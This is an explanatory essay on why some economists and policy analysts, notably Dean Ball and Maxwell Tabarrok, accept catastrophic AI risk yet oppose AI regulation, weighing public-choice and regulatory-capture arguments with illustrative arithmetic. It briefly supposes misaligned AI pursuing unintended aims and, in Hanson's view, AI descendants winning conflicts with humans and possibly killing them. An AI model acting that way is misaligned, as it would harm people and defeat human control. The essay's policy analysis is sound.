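# Accepting AI risk while opposing AI regulation: the public-choice argument, its alternatives and the replies

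## Who accepts AI risk and opposes AI regulation

Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They usually mean either misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen, or misalignment, in which AI systems cause harm by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Most people who take these dangers seriously want governments to act on them. Safety advocates press for binding public measures, ranging from published safety plans to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work.

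A smaller group shares some or all of the worry about AI risk but opposes regulation. These regulation sceptics are mostly American economists and policy analysts with libertarian or pro-growth leanings. They would rather rely on courts, insurers, private auditors, public disclosure or better defences than give officials power over how companies develop AI.

People who accept AI risk and oppose AI regulation believe that advanced AI may do catastrophic harm, but that government control of AI development would not reduce that harm or would have too many drawbacks. In his essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok complained that worry about AI and calls for government control are "highly correlated but they should not be".

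Dean Ball is the clearest example of someone who accepts AI risk and opposes AI regulation. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That September he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, and called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". He also thought most proposals for governing AI were premature. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, he describes himself as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who still has these concerns.

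A person can consistently accept AI risk and oppose AI regulation. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if governments leave AI development alone, q the chance if they control it, L the size of the loss, and C the total harm from control in lost growth, delayed medicines or lost liberty. Control is worth having when (p − q) × L is greater than C. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary sets p near zero, so the left side is close to zero. A regulation sceptic can set p at 10 per cent and still oppose control, either because they think q would be at least as high or because they think C is enormous.

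Those two routes are not equally strong. If L is human extinction, even cutting its probability from 10 to 9 per cent is worth a great deal of lost growth. Ordinary economic costs are therefore a weak objection for a sceptic who accepts a real risk of extinction. Such a sceptic has to argue that government control would not reduce the danger or would increase it, or that C includes another disaster, such as a lasting tyranny.

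### The ideas from public choice

Most of the sceptics' reasons for expecting a bad q or a high C come from public choice, the study of politics on the assumption that voters, officials and firms respond to their own incentives, as people do in markets. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published the field's founding text in 1962. Before then, it was common to treat a market failure, such as pollution, as reason enough for a public remedy. Public-choice economists ask whether the officials in charge have any incentive to apply the remedy well. If they don't, the result may be government failure, which is public action that leaves people worse off than the market failure did.

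The basic mechanism is concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million AI users one dollar a year and delivers the money to four companies. No user will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, but each company stands to gain $50 million a year, which makes hiring lobbyists worthwhile. Economists call this lobbying rent-seeking, which means spending effort to gain wealth through political favours instead of by producing something.

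When this goes on long enough inside one agency, it leads to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the firms or groups it oversees instead of the public. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, traces the idea to the economist George Stigler and applies it to AI using a later refinement, Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. Yandle took the name from American laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from them, though the two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do what the bootleggers wanted, at little political risk.

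In R Street's version, the safety advocates are the Baptists, most of them sincere, and the large AI companies are the bootleggers. Compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones, so a big developer facing stiff competition may welcome a demanding rule. Officials depend on the companies for technical knowledge, and nobody represents entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market.

This is a plausible account of why a company might want to bend a safety rule, but R Street gives no example of a company that has bent an AI rule this way. The harms it lists are all economic: higher costs for consumers, slower growth and less innovation. In the notation above, they all belong to C. A safety advocate might gladly accept a captured rule that entrenched four companies if it also made them careful. Showing that capture would increase the danger takes further steps.

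Sceptics also object to precautionary rules, which forbid an activity until somebody shows it to be safe. The usual template is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark wanted something like the FDA for AI. Ball replied that such a rule would have "tons of side effects" and prevent many good possible futures. He also suspected that none of the leading companies would release a model that looked capable of anything like overthrowing the US government. This relies on the companies' judgement, and a safety advocate would want to know what happens when one of them gets it wrong.

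Bronwyn Howell, a scholar of regulation, described a milder form of precaution in an interview with the American Enterprise Institute, in which companies may release the technology with guardrails that keep any harm small. Howell pointed out that even this approach assumes people know which harms to look for. They roughly do with a medicine, because the people at risk are the ones who take it and earlier testing gives an idea of the unsafe dose.

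### Who holds which version

Ball has changed his position the most, and in more than one direction. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, then supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. According to Wiblin, he changed his mind because of the ability of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. Evidence about p therefore does affect his position. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, except perhaps through engineered disease, and worries more about people losing control of their economy and institutions.

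In 2026 Dean Ball's fears turned towards the state. In June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called a new executive order on AI testing a licensing regime in all but name. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), he warned that a government monopoly of frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties under any president. His warning is a version of C that includes a possible disaster.

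Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that OpenAI had hired Ball to lead a new policy team ahead of its stock market listing. Ball keeps the right to publish his own views, and he opposed licensing before he took the job. Still, the best-known regulation sceptic is now paid by a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general models, and by public-choice reasoning readers should take note of that financial interest.

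Tabarrok makes the boldest claim, that q is higher than p. He accepts that misuse and misalignment are risks and that competition may be pushing companies to go too fast. But he opposes greater government involvement because he expects officials to favour military uses and organised lobbies over the world's long-term safety.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which uses four short fictional scenarios to argue against "heavy" regulation. 1a3orn does not expect every scenario to happen, but does expect the dynamics behind more than one of them to appear if such rules pass.

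Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, concedes less about the danger. In 2026 he was describing AIs as humanity's descendants, who will differ from their makers and win conflicts with them. He accepts some risk that they will kill their ancestors but does not expect it. He would let liability law deter the worst scenarios a little, and he finds the powers needed to enforce a worldwide pause frightening. He is an unusual member of this group because he regards the passing of control from humans to machines, which a safety advocate would count as part of L, as a normal change between generations.

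Tyler Cowen, also an economist at George Mason, has long treated AI catastrophe as one of many futures that nobody can forecast. His recent writing is about rivalry between states. In The Free Press in March 2026, he argued that America's enemies would not slow their AI development even if Washington did. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises the article as arguing against nationalisation because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. By September, Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI risk to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. He doubted this would satisfy Cowen. It also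 settles little, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then very dangerous would buy the same shares as an optimist in the meantime.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer is best known for defending "permissionless innovation". Unlike a precautionary rule, it lets people try new technologies by default and has the law deal with harms as they appear. He has acknowledged that AI carries serious hazards while opposing new agencies and licences for it. R Street, where he has worked, makes a case that doesn't depend on how large the risk is, because lobbyists can exploit a fear whether or not it is justified.

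In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), the legal analyst Kristian Stout accepts that AI is risky ("Of course it is") and adds that electricity, aviation and teenage drivers are risky too. Stout takes the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and wants rules against those specific acts, with perhaps some checks on who gets access to the most sensitive capabilities. Stout opposes general oversight of AI systems, which is the "very large hammer" of the title.

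### People who reach the same verdict for other reasons

These writers differ from people who reject strict rules because they doubt the danger. The most developed statement of that other view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, because building products on a new method and getting organisations to adopt them takes much longer than inventing the method. Fast progress in the laboratory therefore does not by itself refute their view.

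Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion sounds much like Ball's, but their reasoning is different. They oppose drastic interventions and prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks. They argue that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. That argument no longer applies if AI turns out otherwise. Tabarrok's would still apply, and might even be stronger, because governments have more to gain from military use of AI as it becomes more powerful.

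Effective accelerationists, an online movement that formed around 2022, treat faster technological growth as good in itself, and some of them are content for machines to succeed humans. Ball is not one of them. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers an October lecture in which he urged his audience to reject the AI industry's belief that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry hold this belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. He published the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. Hanson is much closer to the accelerationists on this point because he is indulgent towards AI descendants.

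### What they mean by regulation

When sceptics attack "regulation", they usually mean licensing, which requires developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model. 1a3orn imagines an "AI and ML Safety Administration" that rations computing power and must approve each release. Tabarrok objects that many safety proposals would require permits for models the way American environmental law does for construction projects. A central agency would issue the licences, and Ball told Wiblin that interest groups would capture such an agency to protect jobs, whatever its founders had wanted.

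The other common objection is to mandatory technical standards, especially compute thresholds, which apply a law to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball expects these thresholds to become outdated. He counts technical standards among the "easy wins" but objects to fixing their details in law before anyone knows how the technology will develop.

Ball accepts so many measures that "opposes regulation" describes him only loosely. They include compulsory transparency, protection for whistleblowers, lawsuits over harm, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies, licensed by government, that check whether a developer manages its risks adequately. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) even recommend a form of statute that covers large AI developers as companies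 rather than particular models or uses. Ball's preferred comparison is bank supervision, where officials monitor how a firm conducts its business rather than approve each product. Stout accepts much less. He thinks the verification organisations would need so much legal backing that they would amount to state oversight in another form.

Peter Salib, a law professor who is himself sceptical of AI regulation in general, criticised these sceptics in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He was puzzled that writers he admired would agree that AI might kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted rules against such disasters were necessary, then oppose a targeted bill when one was proposed. The complaint is fair against anyone who has agreed that such rules are necessary. Tabarrok never agreed to that, so he is at least consistent. Ball did, and his support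 for SB 53 partly answers the complaint.

Ball went further in the same conversation with Wiblin. He said that working in the White House had made him appreciate the idea of government as a manager of risk, and he thought it was best placed to handle catastrophic risks. He found it plausible that markets, insurance and liability would not deal efficiently with very unlikely disasters, and that "some additional bit of incentive" might be necessary.

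## The theory that regulators' incentives would raise AI risk

Tabarrok expects government involvement to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe, so he has to show more than that regulation wastes money, which would leave the risk unchanged. His essay moves from officials' incentives to what governments themselves would do with AI, and then to what happens to a safety campaign after it wins. Readers objected to every step when he posted it on the discussion site LessWrong.

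### Short-sighted officials and short-sighted firms

Tabarrok describes a government as thousands of people who each look after their own welfare under loose constraints. An elected official gains by pleasing voters at home before the next election. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on people who will not vote in that election, because they live abroad or have not been born. Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Tabarrok therefore expects officials to ignore the risk, as he thinks they have ignored public debt and climate change.

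The remaining 4 per cent are a problem for this argument, because extinction would kill every American voter, every official and all their children. Someone who cared nothing for foreigners would still have a strong reason to prevent it, provided they believed the warning and expected the disaster soon. Seth Herd, one of the commenters, thought that few people in government yet understood the danger, and that some would change their attitude once they saw what it meant for their own grandchildren. The month Tabarrok published, the US Commerce Secretary put Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on misalignment, in charge of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute. That appointment is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials reliably ignore the subject. But the next administration removed "safety" from the institute's name, which is the kind of change one would expect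 from Tabarrok's point about election cycles.

Even if he is right that officials ignore extinction, they would then pass weak rules against it or none at all. The danger would stay about the same, so neglect alone would not make q higher than p.

The argument also depends on whether firms would manage the risk better than regulators. A commenter called cousin_it objected that firms care only about the next quarter's profit, and asked why anyone should trust them with the risk of extinction. Tabarrok answered that firms are better than governments at weighing the future, because the price of an asset reflects what it is expected to earn later. A farmer about to retire has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since doing so would lower the farm's sale price, whereas a politician in a final term has no such asset to sell.

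In the farm example, the owner bears the harm. But if the farmer's fertiliser poisons a river downstream, the price of the farm doesn't fall unless somebody can make the farmer pay. An AI catastrophe is much more like the poisoned river. A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion might earn an extra $20 billion by skipping some tests, which adds one percentage point to the chance that everybody dies. Its shareholders' expected loss would be 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the shortcut would be profitable. If eight billion lives are valued at just $1 million each, the expected loss to the world would be $80 trillion. The shortcut would be profitable even if investors had perfect foresight, because the share price doesn't include other people's losses. The shareholders might still refuse because they would die too, but so would the politicians, and Tabarrok has already assumed that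 this doesn't change how politicians act.

He concedes part of this, writing that firms' incentives are badly misaligned and that the question is whether government can improve them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* gives two cases as examples of competition overriding caution: the gas leak at Bhopal, and the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look timid beside its rivals. Both companies had owners with a stake in the future, so the cases show that asset prices don't reliably prevent such failures, though two disasters are too few to show how often they happen.

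### Governments as users of AI

Tabarrok's better argument is that a law binding private developers will not bind the defence ministry, which has strong reasons to want the most capable systems before its rivals get them. He points to autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel and to US contracts with the defence companies Palantir and Anduril. He expects governments to want AI for policing and propaganda as well. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments restricted civilian use while building enough weapons to threaten everyone. If governments slow down everyone else's AI, he argues, the most dangerous uses will advance relative to the harmless ones.

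One commenter asked how the absence of regulation would prevent governments from working on AI. It wouldn't, because a government can decide how much to spend on military AI separately from whether to restrict companies like OpenAI. Companies also do much of the basic research, for commercial reasons, and armies use the results, so a law that slows the companies should slow the armies too.

Tabarrok predicts a relative gain for military AI, which can happen even if military AI slows down. If civilian AI improves by ten units a year and military AI by eight, and a licensing law cuts these to five and six, military AI gains on civilian AI but advances more slowly than before. The law then makes the world more dangerous only if civilian AI was protecting people from military AI, for instance by strengthening the computer systems that an enemy would attack. This is possible, but Tabarrok doesn't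 argue for it.

Both sides can cite a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, a leading frontier developer. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a court blocked the designation on 26 March. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists the central questions in the dispute, including whether language models should have any role in lethal autonomous weapons and what a contract permitting "any lawful use" allows. Tabarrok can say that the government wanted frontier AI for its own purposes and pressed hard to get it. His critics can say that it did so without licensing anybody, so leaving AI development unregulated did not keep the military away. A sceptic of licensing might reply that a licensing agency would have given officials another way to threaten developers.

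### What interest groups do with fear of AI

Tabarrok also doubts that safety campaigners would get the laws they want, even if their campaign succeeded. He cites the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local newspapers and for the country singer Garth Brooks. In Tabarrok's view, fear of AI had convinced the senators only that their own pet projects were important. He thinks safety campaigners can at best hope to match the success of the 1970s environmental movement, whose laws now obstruct clean energy.

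In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tabarrok argued that even campaigning for one narrow law is risky, because campaigners make their case by frightening people about AI, and that fear then helps to pass other laws, including nonsensical ones. In a related point, he said that nearly every country has farm subsidies, although economists have known for centuries that they are wasteful. In his view, predicting what future technologies will bring is very difficult, and getting a government to steer in the right direction is even harder.

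It is hard to say how large this spillover is. The senators in Tabarrok's example were responding to a warning from the chief executive of an AI company, and company heads have continued to give such warnings. If safety advocates stopped campaigning, the fear would remain, and people who wanted to use it for other purposes would have less competition.

Regulatory capture could also divert a rule from its purpose, but writers on the subject disagree about whether companies would push for more regulation or less. The R Street Institute describes "bootleggers", companies that want more regulation because it would shelter them from competition. By the institute's account, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and the technical lead has changed hands among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. An established company facing such competition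 could use its expertise to influence how a law defines a "developer", so that its rivals bear the costs.

Thomas Metcalf's paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, treats capture as a particular danger for high-tech industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites it for three reasons why: the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It adds that capture does not make all regulation futile. Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that capture does not require corruption. An official who has to ask the companies how their models work may come to see things their way. An insurer or a private auditor would have to ask the same companies, so private oversight shares this weakness.

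Experts on AI policy have mostly worried about industry's influence on regulation. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them in 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts' main fears were that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda. If these experts are right, capture usually leaves the danger about as large as it would have been without a law, whereas Tabarrok predicts that regulation would increase it.

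Moss and Carpenter, who edited the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish between weak and strong capture. Capture is weak if special interests make a rule worse but the public is still better off with it, and strong if the public would be better off without it. They think most regulation is weakly captured and suspect that strong capture is far less common. But their definitions concern the public interest as a whole, so an AI rule could be strongly captured and still reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

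Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent safety advocate, agreed with much of this. He said he had told colleagues that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome. But in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, he objected that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, and want to try it because they think leaving advanced AI unregulated would be even worse. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die without treatment.

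Kokotajlo asked for specific measures rather than more regulation in general. At minimum, he wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build human-level AI in secret. They would also have to publish their reasons for believing that the systems have the goals the company intended, so that outsiders could see if those reasons were weak. The most he asked for was a single United Nations project, with a varied group of countries voting on each major training run.

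He would also have welcomed a complete pause, partly because such a simple rule is harder to capture. He was more worried about the compromise popular at the time, in which companies test their models and take precautions against any risks they find. He feared that large companies would turn this into a pause for everyone but themselves, and said that disillusionment with this compromise was part of why he left OpenAI.

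A duty to report avoids most of Tabarrok's objections. It gives officials no power to refuse a rival's model, so companies have little to lobby for, and it doesn't stop a company from training anything. Ball, who shares many of Tabarrok's premises, supports compulsory transparency. The worry about spillover remains, but one hearing is weak evidence for it. A pause may be hard to capture, but enforcing it requires the kind of power that worries the sceptics most.

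### Rules that go wrong without lobbying

The stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* do not depend on officials being selfish. In one, a safety researcher called Alice cannot get a new model approved because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. She thinks this hardly matters and wants to keep investigating other abilities of the model that look dangerous. Her manager orders her to fix the face recognition or lose her job. Congress wrote the rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries her, and nobody has updated them. 1a3orn thinks real safety laws would misdirect effort in this way all the time, only less visibly, and cites the review boards that vet research on human subjects.

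This would raise the danger only if compliance displaced useful work. If the agency's forms occupy four of a company's ten safety researchers, the company has six left for that work. If the law also leads it to hire five more, it has eleven. So the argument depends on how companies respond, and 1a3orn has no evidence on that beyond the analogy.

In another story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agency refuses, while approving huge runs for the leading AI companies and for military contractors. Its forms suit big organisations' requests, and its officials know those organisations and regard them as national assets. One character says that an agency set up by a coalition with contradictory aims has procedures instead of goals. This bias towards big organisations is a real weakness of any scheme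 that rations computing power. It would do much less harm under a law covering only very large training runs, because a small group would never have to apply.

1a3orn also imagines that a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies. Research continues in China, India and elsewhere, and some American researchers emigrate. Within one to four years the world is back where it was before the ban, except that research is more spread out and takes place in countries that care less about safety. Almost all the safety research done in the meantime turns out to be useless because it was done on weak systems. 1a3orn does not think this exact scenario is likely. The scenario is an argument against a ban by one country, and it depends on how far behind the other countries are and whether they would follow the American example.

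Aircraft makers also have to follow rules that are older than their designs and suit large firms, but few people think flying would be safer without any rules. A sceptic can answer that engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft crash, while AI researchers still disagree about what makes a model dangerous, so an AI law might lock in the opinion of whoever won the political argument that year.

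### Concentrated power

The last of 1a3orn's stories is about monopoly. A law forbids training a large model without a licence, which makes useful open models, the ones anybody can download and modify, illegal. Everyone has to buy intelligence from a few companies, whose profits double. Soon three of them produce more than half of everything manufactured in the United States and dictate policy to the government. This story and the one in which the American companies close cannot both happen, so a reader shouldn't add the two dangers together.

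Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, develops the same fear more fully in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and perhaps licences for frontier models. He argues that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. He concludes that the only way to guarantee safety is to keep the model itself private and let the public use it through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the whole model, so they would become enormously powerful if AI did.

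Everyone who wants power will then try to get a full model by training one, by bribery or theft, or by taking over an organisation that has one. A licensing board that decided who could build such models might become the most powerful body in the world. Enforcement would eventually mean surveillance of ordinary people's computers, because volunteers can link their machines over the internet to train a model together. Howard expects this to lead to violence or subjugation, as large differences in power often have in the past.

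Unlike most objections to regulation, this objection becomes stronger the more powerful one expects AI to be. Howard argues that licensing would do modest, tolerable economic damage if AI progress stalls, but would be disastrous if progress continues.

Howard says both that models are too easy to copy for anyone to control and that control will leave them in a few hands. These claims can be reconciled if, as he thinks, criminals and foreign governments would get copies and only law-abiding people would go without. But he also describes how AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the companies with the best models use them to build better ones and collect more data from their users. Blaming regulation requires knowing how much it would add to the concentration already happening, and Howard gives no estimate.

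Two of Howard's other premises now look weak. He wrote that "we have time", relying on a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Even Ball, a critic of licensing, thought superintelligence by about 2045 more likely than not. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But companies use their models internally before selling them, and Howard himself acknowledged that thieves can copy an unreleased model.

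His alternative is to regulate how people use AI rather than how it is developed. He would hold users liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as chemical laboratories directly. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that division. It uses a mathematical model of two companies that share the revenue from an AI product. The first makes a general-purpose system and decides how much to spend on its safety. The second adapts the system for a particular trade, such as medicine, and can make it safer. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

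Setting a minimum safety level for the second company alone can make the product less safe than having no rule. Suppose, for illustration, that without a rule the first company brings safety up to 3 and the second raises it to 5. If the law requires the second company to reach 4.5, the first stops at 1 to save money, because it knows its partner must reach 4.5 anyway. The second company then has more costly work to do, so it does only the legal minimum, and the product ends up at 4.5. This happens only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached without a rule, and it never happens when the rule applies to the first company alone. Suitable minimums for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without fearing that the other will do too little.

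This rule has a perverse effect without any lobbying, which helps Tabarrok's case. It also applies to users and not developers, which is close to what Howard wanted, but he preferred liability to minimum standards, so the result may not carry over to his proposal. Laufer and colleagues stress that they show what can happen in a simplified market and do not measure anything about real AI laws.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the most serious version of the worry about power in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay. He thought the rules that the most pessimistic people consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at aligning AI with human aims. He was "Not sure" how high that chance was. He had also seen very little serious writing by safety advocates on how capture might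 increase the danger. When another commenter replied that nearly all the policy people they dealt with had thought about it, Ngo said he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts.

Kokotajlo asked which of the proposals people were seriously advocating carried such a risk, and Ngo did not name one there. The risk surely depends on the rule. A requirement to publish test results would give a would-be tyrant almost nothing, but a single world project, which Kokotajlo offered as his maximum, would put the most powerful technology under one authority. Its safety would depend on the member countries continuing to check one another.

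Leaving AI unregulated might also lead to tyranny. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, thinks advanced AI makes tyranny more likely, and supports a pause partly to allow time to prevent it. Kokotajlo supports some kinds of regulation because he expects them to reduce that risk. Ngo's worry is a strong reason to ask what powers a law creates and who could misuse them, but it counts against regulation itself only if regulation makes tyranny more likely.

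### How likely a good rule has to be

All these mechanisms could operate, and so could a rule that works. Some invented figures show what a person would have to believe to favour regulating. Say the chance of catastrophe without a rule is 10 per cent. A good rule cuts it to 6, a captured rule leaves it at 10, and a perverse rule raises it to 13. A good rule therefore gains four percentage points and a perverse one loses three. If g is the chance that the rule turns out good and v the chance that it turns out perverse, regulating reduces the danger when

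4g > 3v.

If v is 40 per cent, g must be more than 30 per cent for a rule to lower the chance of catastrophe. If g is exactly 30 per cent, the probability of a captured rule is also 30 per cent, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 13 = 10 per cent, the same as with no rule.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | How likely a good rule must be |
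|---|---|
| None | More than 30% |
| The chance of a perverse rule is 20% | More than 15% |
| The chance of a perverse rule is 60% | More than 45%, but only 40% is left |
| A perverse rule raises the danger to 11% | More than 10% |
| A perverse rule raises the danger to 16% | More than 60%, which is all that is left |
| A good rule cuts the danger only to 9% | More than 120%, which is impossible |
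| A captured rule still cuts the danger to 9% | More than 20% |
| A captured rule raises the danger to 11% | More than 36% |
| Other costs are as bad as half a point of danger | More than 42.5% |

Small changes in guesses that nobody can check are enough to reverse the conclusion. The row in which a captured rule still cuts the danger to 9 per cent fits Moss and Carpenter's definition of weak capture. If strong capture is rare, the lower figures in the table are more realistic. But Moss and Carpenter only suspected that it is rare, and they were judging ordinary regulation.

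The same arithmetic helps to explain why Ngo and the most pessimistic advocates disagree. Suppose both sides think a good rule would remove two fifths of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 80 per cent, a good rule would cut it by 32 points, while a perverse rule could add at most 20, because risk cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the chance of a perverse rule is 40 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of a good one is enough to break even. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a good rule would remove only four points. If a perverse rule is still 40 per cent likely and would add the same 20 points, perhaps through tyranny, no chance of a good rule is high enough to offset it.

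Kokotajlo's narrow rules do well by this test even if they achieve little. Suppose a reporting law has a 10 per cent chance of backfiring, and that it would raise the danger by half a point if it backfired and lower it by one point if it worked. It would then need only a 5 per cent chance of working for its expected benefit to equal its expected harm.

Public choice theory explains who will lobby over an AI law and why officials may listen. It does not provide a way to estimate whether the chance that a rule will backfire is 40 per cent or 4 per cent, or how much harm the rule would do. Tabarrok, 1a3orn and Howard do not estimate the probability or the harm either.

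## The dispute over what regulators can know and when they should act

Many regulation sceptics think nobody yet knows enough to decide well what to require of AI developers. This argument would apply even if the officials in charge cared only about preventing a catastrophe and no lobbyist could reach them, so it could be right even if Tabarrok is wrong about officials' incentives.

Dean Ball made the argument in February 2026 about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he noted that there were no safety standards for frontier models, no cybersecurity rules for the companies and their data centres, and no testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He thought these things mattered, but he opposed imposing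 them at that point because he doubted that policymakers could design any of them effectively and thought an attempt would probably make the companies' practices worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change which standards were possible and desirable. He therefore considered trusting the companies "the best option on the table", though he wanted private bodies to check that they kept their promises.

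Ball doesn't describe a standard that would have made things worse, and his doubt applies more to some of the missing rules than to others. Nobody has much experience of testing an AI that another AI designed, but protecting secrets from foreign spies is an old problem. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that parts of government know more about it than almost any company does. They suggest voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of its contracts.

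Ball's forecasts also make waiting look riskier than he acknowledges. In his cautious scenario, automated research produces noticeably better models every month or two, so a detailed standard would soon be out of date. In his most dramatic scenario, superintelligence arrives between a few months and a couple of years after automation begins in earnest. Congress might then have no time to act between learning what a good standard looks like and needing one. A reader from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI was still speeding up research only modestly and that full automation was probably some years away. That would leave more time, but the reader conceded that full automation might happen within the year.

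### Governments that wait for the problem

In his interview with Wiblin, Ball gave a more general reason for waiting. He said that government, "especially in a democratic society, is sort of meant to be reactive", responding when the public feels that something is wrong. People can bet their own money on a guess about the future, but he thinks they need much more confidence before imposing that guess on millions of others.

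Ball also thinks early rules are hard to change. For example, if an AI company one day has a market value of $50 trillion, the public may need open models to stop it from dominating everyone else, but a law passed now against misuse might already have destroyed them. He added that he didn't know whether open models would turn out to be terrible. As a technical example, models might keep learning after release, either by rereading an enormous record of past work or by changing their own internal settings. A regulator who tests a model once before release would learn much less about the second kind.

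Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and for biosecurity, where specific technical defences exist. These exceptions make his position more reasonable but less "reactive", because a measure like screening orders for synthetic DNA is a precaution against a disaster that hasn't happened. He seems to require that a danger be specific enough for someone to say what would prevent it.

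Waiting for a disaster before regulating works only if people can recover from the first one. On a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist John Cochrane compared AI to aviation, where people fixed problems as they appeared. But a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most and leaves wreckage for investigators to study. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it, and an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone agreed on a rule.

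Ball can answer that a bad law may be hard to reverse too. Winter and Bullock share that worry and note that only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. Still, people who live under a bad law can eventually repeal it. Irreversible harm is a good reason to act early if some measure would help, so the dispute again depends on whether anybody can design one.

### Cowen's informal regulation

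Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in early March 2026 that if AI legislation had passed in 2024, it would already be "badly out of date", because few outsiders then worried about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. He also thought Congress "simply isn't up to the job".

California's SB 1047 is a good test of the claim. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should set such definitions because it can revise them faster than a legislature can pass a new bill. With an outdated threshold, the law would have missed some dangerous models but still covered the most expensive ones. A sceptic needs a further argument to show that a law like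 this would do harm, rather than too little good.

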